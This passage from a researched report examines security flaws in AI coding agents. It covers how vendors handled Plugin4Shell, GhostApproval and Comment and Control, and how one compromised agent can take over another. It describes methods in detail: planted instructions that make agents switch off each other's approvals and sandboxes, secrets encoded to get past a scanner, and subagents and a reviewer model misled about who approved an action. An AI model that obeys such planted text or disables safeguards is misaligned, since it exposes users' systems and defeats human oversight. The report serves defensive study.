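Those ranges would answer the question for only some flaws. The WhatsApp record gives both ends of its range. OpenClaw's version numbers appear to follow release dates, so that flaw was probably open for about 11 weeks. Another NixOS record, about untrusted plugins, gives only an upper limit, with versions before 2026.5.22 affected. In such cases, a researcher could use Zhang and colleagues' list of fixes to trace the faulty lines back through the project's history. This works poorly when the flaw is a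 missing check, because there may be no faulty line to trace.

### The defences OpenClaw added

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that its developers had continuously strengthened its defences. New devices and people sending direct messages had to be paired with the assistant before using it. Group chats, plugins and tools had allowlists. Containers could isolate public conversations, tools and browsers. Automated checks scanned skills for malware and looked for unsafe settings.

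The review also found serious gaps. By default, the user's main session ran outside the sandbox, with the same access as the user. The agent could also access its own code and settings, so text planted by an attacker might lead it to switch off its protections. Eykholt and colleagues attribute this to letting an agent act as its user, and they think no ordinary patch would fix it.

The allowlists were also hard to understand. An owner could set rules for the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated precedence rules determined which applied. An automatic audit can detect a setting that is always dangerous, but not a rule that differs from what the owner intended. OpenClaw had published formal verification work, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, but had withdrawn it by the time of the review, so IBM could not assess it.

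According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw originally passed its sandbox's container settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. Someone who could influence those settings could give the container access to the rest of the computer. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, because almost no checking had existed before.

In its April post, OpenClaw said it had also moved functions out of the core program into plugins, started testing complete agent tasks on every proposed code change, and reduced the exposure of passwords in prompts and logs. It said it had designed the assistant for "one trusted person per agent" and advised companies to give separate agents to people who do not trust each other.

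Version 2.0, released at the end of August, made that advice harder to follow. *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of an article in The Register, says the release let several people share one agent and its context through the cloud. It also added a sandbox for untrusted code, which was off by default, and a password store that did not encrypt its contents on disk. In November, Perry's opinion piece for TechRadar, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026), still described the product as a major security challenge.

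The security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw in September, under an OpenAI programme. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own announcement, the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed all the actionable ones in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

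Several causes resembled those from the spring. Permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next, the same thing could have several internal names, and OpenClaw sometimes checked one action but then performed another. The smaller number of flaws does not prove that the product had become safer, because a single audit cannot be compared with months of reports from many researchers. If Trail of Bits repeated the same audit on a later release, comparing the two results would be a better way to judge OpenClaw's progress than the running total of advisories.

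## Why do vendors and users leave known flaws unfixed?

A vendor may leave a known flaw open because it holds the user responsible, controls only part of the system or has retired the product, or because the fix would remove a feature. Users often stay on vulnerable versions because a new release might break something, or because nobody told them it contained a security fix. Most of these reasons come up with Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers reported to four vendors in the same month.

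### One missing check in four agents

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each plugin. The plugin's author usually controls the repository that holds the code, so the author could change the code after it passes a review. To prevent this, a marketplace can pin the plugin to one commit, a snapshot of the code that the version-control program Git identifies by a 40-character string. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

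In May 2026, researchers at Air Security, a firm that sells protection against malicious add-ons, found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install code other than the pinned commit, the exact version specified for installation. According to Air Security, each agent requested that commit from Git but never checked what it received. A Git branch, which is a named line of development, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit's identifier, and Git used the branch when the name was ambiguous. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit first, but could replace it in the next step because of a similar ambiguity between names.

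Constantin explains that one extra line can fix this by comparing the code on disk with the pin and stopping the installation if they differ.

Automatic updates also exposed people who had installed a plugin months earlier, when it was harmless. By default, Claude Code and Codex fetch updates in the background. After a marketplace reviewed a plugin's new version and moved the pin to the new commit, an attacker's code could arrive without the user doing anything. For this reason the researchers call the flaw "zero-click" remote code execution.

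The label omits the conditions for an attack. The attacker must control the plugin's repository and, to reach existing users, must wait for the marketplace to update the pin. Against the first three agents, the attacker also needs a hosting service that accepts branch names resembling commit identifiers, as Bitbucket and privately run Git servers do but GitHub does not. 三村 (2026) reported in *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」 プラグイン更新のSHA固定を回避* that no real attack had come to light by late September.

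Air Security also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability (one that reaches users through a supplier) in the agent ecosystem. That claim seems to conflict with the firm's earlier research, in which it spread a malicious skill to more than 26,000 agents. Its account of the missing check is better supported, because OpenAI's changelog for Codex lists a change that adds it.

### Four vendors, four responses

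Air Security reported its findings to the vendors in June and published them on 17 September. The next day, Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reported four different outcomes. The table adds dates from Digital Matters, a technology site that later compared the researchers' account with the vendors' pages. Air Security gives only the month of its reports to the vendors, so the times in the table are upper or lower limits.

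| Agent | Position on 18 September 2026 | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Fixed within about two weeks |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0, which Air Security verified on 12 August | Fixed within about ten weeks |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | Open for at least 11 weeks |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, as Google confirmed on 4 August | Open for at least 11 weeks |

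The vendors had published little. When Digital Matters checked on 27 September, the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed but did not mention the pin, so the version number is known only from the researchers' account of what Anthropic told them. The site found no sign of a fix for Copilot, whose documentation described pinned plugins as immune to branch changes. It found no CVE or vendor advisory for any of the four agents.

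GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot, explained that its platform already blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. GitHub's block protects people whose plugins come from GitHub, but not companies that keep their plugins on their own servers.

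### Holding the user responsible

Vendors often reject a report by arguing that the user agreed to the action. The security firm Wiz tested this argument with GhostApproval, an attack on six coding assistants. Like SymJack, the attack relies on symbolic links.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. In Wiz's test, however, Claude noted in its reasoning that the file was a link to Claude's settings. The approval request mentioned only a settings file in the project, so the user approved the edit without learning which file it would change.

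Anthropic rejected Wiz's report but changed Claude Code anyway. It added a warning around the time of the report, and versions from 2.1.173 onward determine where a link leads. How a vendor classifies a flaw still affects customers, because companies can track flaws that receive CVE identifiers, as Amazon's and Cursor's did.

The argument that the user consented is even weaker for Windsurf. It wrote the change to disk before showing the user the buttons to accept or reject it, so the attacker already had access by the time the user could refuse.

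Vendors don't always apply the argument consistently. Google fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity, but in May it had declined to treat SymJack, a similar attack on its command-line agents, as a vulnerability. Google may have treated the two attacks differently because they used different tools to write the file, but in both cases the user was mistaken in much the same way about what would change.

In 2025, the security firm Tenable reported that Copilot Chat could follow instructions hidden in file names. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor will not fix the flaw because it believes the "Workspace Trust" feature, which asks users whether they trust a folder, should deal with the problem. The vendor had some grounds for this view, since Tenable's attacks required the victim to approve several actions, and an attacker who wanted fewer approvals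 had to plant more files.

Vendors do need to limit which user-approved actions count as vulnerabilities. If every harmful one counted, an agent that runs commands would always have vulnerabilities. But trusting a whole folder or tagging a bug report for the assistant that IBM's team tested is weak evidence that the user agreed to a particular action. The vendor's case is strongest when the user saw an accurate description of the specific action and could still refuse it.

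### When a fix would cost a feature

Some flaws are hard to separate from the product's purpose. Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed this with "Comment and Control", an attack on agents that run in GitHub's automated workflows. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how they planted instructions in bug reports, comments and the titles of proposed changes. The agents then revealed secret keys through GitHub, so the attacker did not need a server to receive them.

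GitHub's Copilot agent had three defences against this, and Guan got past all of them. The first hid secrets from the commands the agent ran but, as in Gemini CLI, not from the program that started those commands. Guan then encoded the secrets so that GitHub's scanner would not recognise them, and the agent sent them out in an ordinary code change, which the firewall allowed.

GitHub first called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", but later reopened the report and paid $500. An agent that fixes bugs has to read bug reports from strangers and submit code, and blocking either would remove much of the reason to use it. GitHub could instead keep valuable secrets away from the agent, and in March it announced plans to narrow access to secrets and add a firewall for outgoing traffic. GitHub may have left the flaw open to protect the feature, but it has not said so.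 That is an inference from how the agent works, and the work of redesigning the workflow system could explain the delay equally well.

Vendors sometimes fix a flaw even when the fix will disrupt users. In April, Google changed Gemini CLI so that it no longer trusted folders automatically, although Google expected this to break some customers' workflows. OpenClaw made the opposite choice in August, when it released a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default.

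### When several parties share the system

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fixed their products and workflows after Meged's reports, but SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* says that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Each repository's owner decides who can start the agent and which secrets it holds, so the vendor can only publish safer defaults and warn people. Some of these configurations may not be exploitable, because Novee counted those that resembled the vulnerable ones.

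With Plugin4Shell, the plugin's author, the hosting service, the marketplace and the maker of the agent all have some control. A marketplace could accept plugins only from hosts that refuse misleading branch names, but that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not stop the separate version of the flaw in Gemini CLI. Air Security therefore argues that only the agent can restore the guarantee, because the agent turns the pin into files on the user's computer. Air Security sells an alternative marketplace, so this argument suits its business, but the technical point holds because none of the other parties sees which code ended up on the disk.

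GitHub hosts code and also makes Copilot. The researchers complained about its role as Copilot's maker, but its answer relied on its role as a host.

### Retired software that people still use

Google left Gemini CLI unpatched because it was retiring the product. In June it moved individual users to a newer agent, Antigravity CLI. Retiring it spares Google the work of maintaining two products, but does not remove Gemini CLI from anyone's computer. Help Net Security notes that existing copies stay exposed indefinitely.

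The retirement is also only partial. 三村 reports that Gemini CLI continues for enterprise customers. Google's refusal to patch matters most to them, since they have the least reason to think the product has ended.

Moving to Antigravity removes this flaw because, according to Help Net Security, Antigravity has no plugin pins to bypass. But having no pins does not guarantee that a plugin stays unchanged after review. Antigravity CLI was also among the agents vulnerable to SymJack in May, so customers who moved would have exchanged one known weakness for another unless Google had fixed the second by then.

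### Is this "normalization of deviance"?

Rehberger's explanation goes beyond individual decisions. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage that the design did not allow for in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttle kept returning safely, and after each flight the engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. That judgement became the standard for the next flight. When Challenger launched in cold weather, the seals failed and all seven people aboard died.

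In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) summarised Rehberger's argument that companies let a language model's output trigger actions with real consequences, even though they know the output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less cautious and eventually drop human review. Rehberger says they mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of strong security. Willison had long worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a financial loss large enough to make headlines.

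Willison describes the concept as organisations ignoring safety protocols and getting away with it. Vaughan's account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is more troubling because she found that the engineers had largely followed NASA's rules, and each change in what they accepted seemed reasonable to them. A vendor with a written security policy and regular reviews could come to accept known flaws in the same way.

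A record with no incidents is poor evidence that an agent is secure. In a hypothetical example, one job in 10,000 contains planted instructions, and the agent always obeys them. A company that runs 1,000 jobs still has about a 90% chance of meeting no attack (0.9999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.905), and its record would then look the same as if the agent resisted every attack. Real attackers would make the record even less informative, because they may wait until an agent has access worth stealing.

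Leaving a flaw open can also be a sensible decision. If exploiting it requires an unlikely combination of circumstances and the repair would disrupt thousands of customers, the vendor may do more good by working on something else. To tell such a decision from drift, an outsider would want to know whether the vendor:

- recorded its reasons at the time, along with what would make it reconsider;
- tested the product by attacking it, instead of relying on the lack of incidents;
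- told the people who bear the risk.

Anthropic's position on symbolic links partly meets the first condition, since its published rules already excluded them when Utevsky reported SymJack. Anthropic did poorly on the third condition because the people at risk saw an incomplete description of the change. Google made a clear decision about Gemini CLI and offered a replacement, but as of 27 September Digital Matters had found no advisory telling existing users why they should switch. GitHub explained its position on Copilot, but the explanation does not cover plugins from other hosts.

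Access and approvals are closer to what Rehberger has in mind. Anthropic openly grants Claude more access than it once would have. It also tests its own products by attacking them and publishes error rates for auto mode, which looks more like taking a considered risk than complacency. But Anthropic has not said what error rate would make it withdraw the feature, and without such a limit it is hard to rule out a gradual drift toward accepting more risk.

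Rehberger's argument would gain support if vendors loosened their controls after periods without incidents, regardless of their test results. If they loosened controls only after results improved, and tightened them again when results got worse, deliberate acceptance of risk would be the better explanation. The public cases are too few and too varied to settle this, so it would take vendors' internal records of when and why they changed each default.

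### Fixes that arrive without an announcement

Even when a vendor fixes a flaw promptly, users may not know they need the new version. The security firm Backslash examined this in 2026 by reading Claude Code's change log for every version from April to early June. It picked out the changes that affected security and matched each one to its version and release date, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem*.

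It found more than 30 fixes, including some for prompt injection, data poisoning and flaws that let an attacker run code. One flaw let a single added character defeat the safeguard against catastrophic deletions, such as erasing a whole codebase. Another leaked login credentials, and a third allowed an agent to plant a back door in files that run whenever the user opens a command shell.

Anthropic had listed these fixes in the log but had not publicised them, so users who waited for a security notice instead of reading every entry would have missed them. Backslash also reported that Anthropic had addressed every issue on its list, and said the company tends to "patch fast and document more than anyone". The study therefore offers evidence about how users learn of fixes, but none that Anthropic neglected these flaws.

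The count depends on what Anthropic chose to include in its release notes and on what Backslash considered relevant to security. It could be too low, because Backslash's method cannot find fixes that the notes omit. For example, the notes for version 2.1.179, published just after the study period, left out the fix for Plugin4Shell. Like OpenClaw's advisory totals, the count does not show how long each flaw had been open.

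### An unstable version or a vulnerable one

Claude Code updates itself for most users, who would have received these fixes automatically. Others update later. Their company may test new versions first, or stay on one version because of regulation. Some users have computers with no internet connection, and some install updates by hand or don't want to interrupt a long session.

CyberScoop reports that developers typically wait a week or more to update because new releases often cause performance or stability problems. Claude Code had 16 versions in the first half of June, and Codex had six. At Claude Code's pace, a developer who waited a week would be seven or eight versions behind. Backslash co-founder Yossi Pik says such users must either install the newest version, which may be unstable, or wait and hope that nobody attacks them in the meantime.

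Delaying a fix is more dangerous once attackers know about the flaw. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in June and the researchers published it in September, so a company that installed the fix a week late still had it almost three months before the flaw was described publicly. But when a change log describes a flaw, attackers can read about it the day the fix ships, and a company that waits a week spends all seven days exposed to a publicly known flaw.

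This gives vendors a reason to keep quiet, especially when several products share a flaw. OpenAI named the missing plugin check in the change log for a release that was available by 12 August. Copilot and Gemini CLI still had the same flaw then, and a knowledgeable reader might have thought to test them. But keeping quiet offers limited protection, because anyone can compare two versions of a program and look for what changed. Meged used Anthropic's patches in much this way to decide where to look next.

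A vendor could at least mark a release as containing a security fix and publish the details later. It could also add security fixes to an older, more stable version, so that cautious users could get them without new features. OpenClaw appears to have done this when it fixed the flaws found in its audit in two series of versions. Maintaining two versions takes more work, and every fix has to be correct in both.

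### Disclosure rules and time to patch

Vendors have not settled on when a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. They responded differently to closely related Comment and Control attacks. Anthropic rated the severity of its own flaw 9.4 out of 10, Google paid a $1,337 bounty, and GitHub at first called the problem a known limitation. Anthropic also reversed its own decision on Rehberger's Files API report, first closing it and then accepting it. Bounties for individual bypasses do not establish a general rule either.

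If a vendor's rule for what counts as a security flaw is unclear, it is harder for researchers to know where to send a report and for customers to know which flaws they will be told about. A clearer rule could list the effects that count, such as data leaving an account or a command running without approval, regardless of how the attacker caused them. The vendor would then not have to decide first whether the model or the harness was at fault.

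Nobody appears to have measured how long agent vendors usually take to fix a flaw. Documented cases range from a fix within about two weeks, for Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, to more than five months without a formal response from Cursor about its unprotected settings folder. Averaging these cases would mislead, because researchers are more likely to write about a dramatic flaw or a slow vendor than about a routine repair. A fair comparison would need to record when the vendor received each accepted report, when the fix shipped and when users were told. It would also need to include rejected reports, or a vendor could improve its average by declaring difficult flaws out of scope.

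## How can one compromised agent take over another?

A compromised agent can take over another by changing something the other trusts, such as a settings file, a message or a program they share. This is called cross-agent escalation. It can give an attacker abilities the first agent lacked, such as running commands without approval or working outside a sandbox.

The attack needs three conditions:

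1. An attacker can influence the first agent, usually through prompt injection.
2. The first agent can write something that the second will read.
3. The second agent treats that material as trusted.

Suppose a developer uses one agent to research software libraries on the web and another to write and run code, both in the same project folder. The research agent can't run programs, but it can save notes. An attacker's web page leads it to add a line containing a command to the coding agent's instruction file. When the developer next opens the coding agent, it loads the line as if the developer had written it and runs the command.

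Removing any one condition stops this attack. If the research agent could write only to its own notes folder, it couldn't change the instruction file. The coding agent might still read the notes, but they would enter its prompt as ordinary data, and the attacker would need a second successful prompt injection.

Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Norm Hardy's 1988 account of the problem to coding agents. Hardy wrote that such a program "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. A coding agent takes instructions from both the user and whatever text it last retrieved. When two agents are involved, one makes the harmful change and the other carries out the harmful action, perhaps days later, so neither agent's checks cover the whole attack.

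Agents can affect each other by four routes. They may share files, or a memory that keeps text for later sessions. These two routes overlap because many agents keep their memory in ordinary files. A main agent may also send a direct message to a subagent, a helper it starts for part of a job. Finally, agents may share cloud permissions or the cloud environment where their code runs.

### Copilot changes Claude Code's settings

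In September 2025, Rehberger demonstrated how a compromised agent can use files to take over another company's agent. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes a developer who uses GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on the same code. An attacker's planted text hijacks Copilot and makes it add a malicious helper program to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next opens Claude Code, it loads these settings and runs the program. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

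Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate security fix. He added that the company might look into better protections.

The month before, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that let Copilot turn off its own approvals. Other vendors had also begun to stop agents from changing their own settings without permission. Willison (2025) pointed out that running several agents together reintroduces the vulnerability.

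An agent's self-protection applies only to its own actions. Copilot's harness can block Copilot from editing its own settings, but it may treat Claude Code's settings as an ordinary project file. Claude Code's harness can't stop that edit because it checks only Claude Code's actions. The operating system usually doesn't help either, because both agents run under the developer's account, which has permission to edit both files.

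### Kaplan's tests in both directions

Six months later, the agents had become better at protecting themselves, but the weakness remained. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (David Kaplan, 23 March 2026) describes experiments with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Kaplan found the technique independently and learned of Rehberger's work after writing his post.

Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default but often asked for approval. Codex asked less often and ran in a sandbox that let it write to the project but not to its own settings folder. When Kaplan directly asked either agent to weaken its own settings, it generally refused or the sandbox stopped it. Codex had been less careful only two minor versions earlier, and Kaplan had reported that to OpenAI.

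Kaplan first put instructions for Claude Code and Codex in one file, telling each to weaken the other's settings. Both tended to recognise the plan and refuse. He then separated the instructions so that each agent saw only the part about the other. This time, each agent changed the other's settings to turn off approvals and sandboxing, which would take effect the next time the developer started that agent.

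The agents' caution depended on whether they could see the whole plan. Each treated its own settings as sensitive but protected the other product's settings less. Codex's sandbox had a similar gap. It locked Codex's settings folder but left the rest of the project writable, including Claude Code's settings, so Codex could help an attacker without leaving the sandbox.

Kaplan gives no success rates, so his tests show that the attack can work but not how reliably. The tests also assume that the attacker already controls the project's instruction files, for example because the developer has opened a malicious project. Claude Code and Codex load those files with the user's authority. An attacker who can plant text only on a web page would first have to get an agent to obey that text or copy it into an instruction file.

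### Folders that several products read

Some agents share files. Li and colleagues found that nine of the 12 harnesses they studied load skills from the same folder in the user's home directory. Hermes Agent, OpenCode and another agent, Pi-mono, can also read the instruction file designed for Claude Code if they don't find a higher-priority one. These conventions save users from writing the same instructions for every product, but they let one planted file reach several agents.

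An attacker may not have to wait for a restart, because Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw watch their skill folders and load a changed skill immediately. But Li and colleagues tested each product separately, so they identified possible openings between products but did not demonstrate an attack through them.

A file can also carry an attack through a series of agents. *CARI* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which planted text tells a coding agent to send a made-up network address to a mock server and then write a new test file containing an equivalent instruction. A fresh agent runs that file and, if it obeys the instruction, writes another file for the next agent. The agents share no conversation or memory, so the instruction can spread only through the files. A step counts as successful only if the agent both sends the address and plants the instruction again. For the attack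 to spread outside the laboratory, someone would also have to run each new file with another agent.

### Messages that appear to come from the user

When agents message each other directly, an attacker may not need to change a file. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. When a main agent gives a subagent a task, the harness puts the task into the subagent's prompt as a message from the user, even if the main agent copied it from an attacker's file.

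In one run, instructions in a file told Codex to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the computer. Codex read the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. In another run, planted text led Codex to pass the same job to a subagent. The subagent used the same model, but it started the server because the request appeared to come from the user.

Codex can also use a separate model to review risky actions. That reviewer rated the server as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action." The user had not approved it. The risk rating was correct, but the reviewer had received a false record of who made the request.

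The researchers then tried 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a password or deleting a database. They first used three known kinds of attack that did not involve a subagent, with ten attempts for each. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted every attempt. Qwen Code and OpenCode each failed on one goal, while Gemini CLI failed on up to seven, depending on the method. When the researchers had the main agent pass the task to a subagent, they achieved all 13 goals on all six products. Three of the products offered automatic review, but it did not prevent any of the 13.

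This is stronger evidence about authority than the study by Li and colleagues provides, because it compares planted text before and after the harness raises its status. The comparison is not exact, since the attacks without a subagent used different wording. He and colleagues also report an average success rate of 97.3%, but that counts only attacks where the main agent had passed on the task, and leaves out those where it ignored the planted text.

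The main agent and subagent belong to the same product, so this attack does not give the attacker a second vendor's access. It defeats the user's protections by making an attacker's request look like the user's own. Saved goals and scheduled tasks created the same problem without a subagent, because the harness later put the stored text back into the prompt as a user message.

### One edit permission in Google's agent platform

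Agents in the cloud can affect each other without exchanging text. On 7 July 2026, the security firm Varonis described a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud platform that companies use to build customer service chatbots. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), anyone with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of others in the same cloud project.

Dialogflow lets developers add Python code, called Code Blocks, to a conversation. Google ran the Code Blocks of every agent in a project in one shared environment, which customers could not inspect or control. Varonis found that a Code Block could overwrite the file that ran all the others. An attacker's version of that file could read conversations and post messages as any affected chatbot, for instance asking users to enter their passwords again. The attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards, and Google's logs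 would not show the change to the shared file.

This bypassed an access restriction that Google offered its customers. Google Cloud's *Access control* page explains how to give an account access to only one Dialogflow agent in a project. A company could follow those instructions correctly and still expose its other agents through the shared environment.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw affected only agents that used Code Blocks, and the attacker needed permission to edit one of those agents. The likely attacker was therefore a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account. The attacker controlled the first agent by editing it, and the other agents trusted the shared file because it was part of the platform, so the attack didn't require tricking a language model.

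Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June, but did not assign a CVE. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said it had fully mitigated the problem, knew of no compromised customers, and that customers did not need to do anything. Varonis, however, says that it and Google recommend checking past changes to chatbots for suspicious edits. Both can be true, because the repair doesn't reveal earlier attacks. Since the logs did not record the overwritten file, the absence of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

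Editing rights had caused similar problems in Dialogflow before. VulDB's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX prior 2025-02 Dialogflow Service Agent privileges management* entry describes a flaw that let someone with permission to edit one type of connection gain access to the whole project. Tenable (2025) reported in June that permission to edit an agent's tools let a user run other cloud services without the usual permission. Google fixed that flaw too. In all three cases, Google gave people who could edit an agent more power than the permission suggested. The cases involved different features, so they don't show that an earlier fix was incomplete.

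Broad cloud permissions can also expose data without giving an attacker control of another agent. Unit 42, the research team at security firm Palo Alto Networks, compromised an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform and used its default permissions to read data elsewhere in the customer's project. The team also reached restricted source code in one of Google's projects. VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions* article reports that Google revised its documentation and changed how developers deploy these agents.

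### Which routes have strong evidence?

A September 2026 review shows that researchers have studied some attacks between agents much more than others. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 197 works and sorted the attacks into eight recurring paths. For each path, the table counts the main works they cite, all of which had passed peer review or been cited at least ten times.

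| Attack path | Main works cited |
|---|---|
| Manipulating a group's vote, debate or shared decision | 13 |
| Spreading through messages and shared memory | 11 |
| Leaking information between agents | 11 |
| Misusing authority that one agent passes to another | 10 |
| Combining inputs that seem harmless separately | 10 |
| Changing message routes or agents' roles | 7 |
| Redirecting another agent's goals | Sparse: 4 related works |
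| Blocking shared resources or controls | Sparse: 1 direct work |

Two of the eight paths, spreading and misused authority, are the closest to cross-agent escalation, and both have substantial evidence. There is much less evidence on whether one agent can redirect another's goals for long, rather than briefly change its behaviour. None of the eight paths specifically covers shared cloud permissions, so the Dialogflow case is more informative on that subject.

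Yang and colleagues found 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Comparing the result with a single agent would have made sense in 21 of these, but only six made the comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether having several agents caused the harm, because a planted instruction might have worked just as well on one agent alone. Kaplan's informal tests do include a useful comparison. The agents generally refused to weaken their own settings but changed each other's.

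The laboratory systems also differ from a developer's computer. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the group of agents stayed the same, and the other two allowed limited additions under one administrator. Many of the evaluations used artificial tasks with assigned roles, and ten used deception games or negotiations. These tests hardly cover the case where a developer installs a second vendor's agent halfway through a project.

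Demonstrations on real products avoid some of these problems, but each has its own limits:

| Route | Demonstration on real products | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files | Rehberger: Copilot to Claude Code; Kaplan: Claude Code and Codex in both directions | No success rates |
| Direct messages | He and colleagues: six coding agents | Main agent and subagent belong to one product |
| Shared memory | Li and colleagues: planted text lasted into later sessions | Each test used one product |
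| Shared cloud environment | Varonis: Dialogflow CX | Attacker needed permission to edit an agent |

Researchers staged all of these attacks. Yang and colleagues warn that a failure in a controlled test does not show that the same failure is common in systems people use.

### Two agents, two directions; five agents, twenty

The number of possible attacks between agents grows faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents could in principle attack the *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible combinations of attacker and target. Two agents have 2 × 1 = 2 combinations, and five have 5 × 4 = 20. A sixth agent adds ten more, because it could attack each of the other five and each of them could attack it.

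Each direction of attack between two agents needs a separate check. For example, a sandbox might stop Codex from changing Claude Code's settings, but Claude Code could still change Codex's if it runs outside a sandbox.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because most pairs may share nothing. For example, a company might have two coding agents in one project, a mail assistant, a meeting recorder and a customer chatbot. If only the coding agents share any files, messages, memory or permissions, an attack can spread in at most two of the 20 possible directions. Each of those two also requires the compromised agent to be able to write something the other trusts. An attack graph can record these conditions for each pair.

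A shared folder can also let many agents attack each other. If five agents could all write to a folder and load skills from it, an attacker who controlled any one of them could try to reach the other four, which makes 20 possible pairs of attacker and target. Protecting the folder would close this route for every pair, so a list of what the agents share is more useful for planning repairs than the number of pairs.

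### Separate workspaces

Giving each agent its own copy of a project stops it from directly changing files in another agent's copy. OpenAI made a similar change after Meged showed that an earlier Codex run could alter instructions for a later one. Using separate copies creates extra work because someone has to move useful changes between them. An agent that reviews another's code also still has to receive that code.

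An attacker's text can spread the same way. A developer who merges all the changes from one copy may also merge a modified instruction file. Keeping agents in separate project folders doesn't stop them from sharing a skill folder in the user's home directory or the same cloud permissions.

Separation must also hold when an attacker fully controls one workspace. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source agents that look for security weaknesses in other systems. Many of these products divide the job between a central program that directs the work and a container that runs commands. An attacker who controlled the system under test could take over the container and, in ten of the 12 products, go on to compromise the operator's computer. Three of those ten had no sandbox. In the other seven, weak boundaries and excessive permissions made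 the container much less protective than it appeared. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that designers assume the model will behave maliciously.

### Protected settings

A company can keep important settings outside the project and stop agents from changing them. Claude Code and Codex both support managed settings, which take priority over those in a project. Kaplan notes that administrators have to turn on and configure these protections separately for every agent. Strict settings may also block changes that developers legitimately need.

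Managed settings can keep an agent's approvals and sandbox in place even if another agent edits its project settings. They do not automatically protect instruction files and skills, which the other agent could still edit to make the first agent misuse its access. The folder that holds the managed settings must also be secure. Vaughan (2026) explains that an ordinary user could plant managed settings for Claude Code on Windows until Anthropic moved the unprotected settings folder.

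Vendors could also stop their agents from writing to other agents' settings. Rehberger suggests that agents should at least ask before writing to hidden files and folders, where many products keep their settings. Vendors would then not need a complete list of each other's files, but the requests would interrupt some ordinary work and would not cover instruction files with visible names.

### Fresh approval after a change

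The second agent could also protect itself by recording which settings and instructions the user approved, and asking again if they change. This would work even if the change came from a product its vendor had never heard of. An agent that asks about a folder only when the user first opens it lacks this protection.

Some harnesses load new skills while they are running, so the agent would have to check for unapproved changes whenever it loads a file. In a busy project, colleagues may change instructions every day, so users could soon tire of these approval requests too. Each request would need to show what had changed and what the change would allow. An unattended job has nobody to ask, so it would have to stop or continue with the last approved version.

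Approving files would not prevent the subagent attack, because the false authority comes from a message. The harness could instead tell the subagent and the reviewer that the request came from a file. This is harder when the main agent rewrites the request, because the new text may mix the user's wishes with the attacker's.

After an attack succeeds, cleaning up the first agent is not enough. Yang and colleagues found that researchers study recovery less directly than prevention, although harmful text can survive in memory, files and permissions after its source is gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inspecting and rebuilding startup settings, skills, plugins and any configuration copied between machines. A user who only clears the conversation history could leave behind the file that compromises the next agent.

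## Have attackers exploited these flaws?

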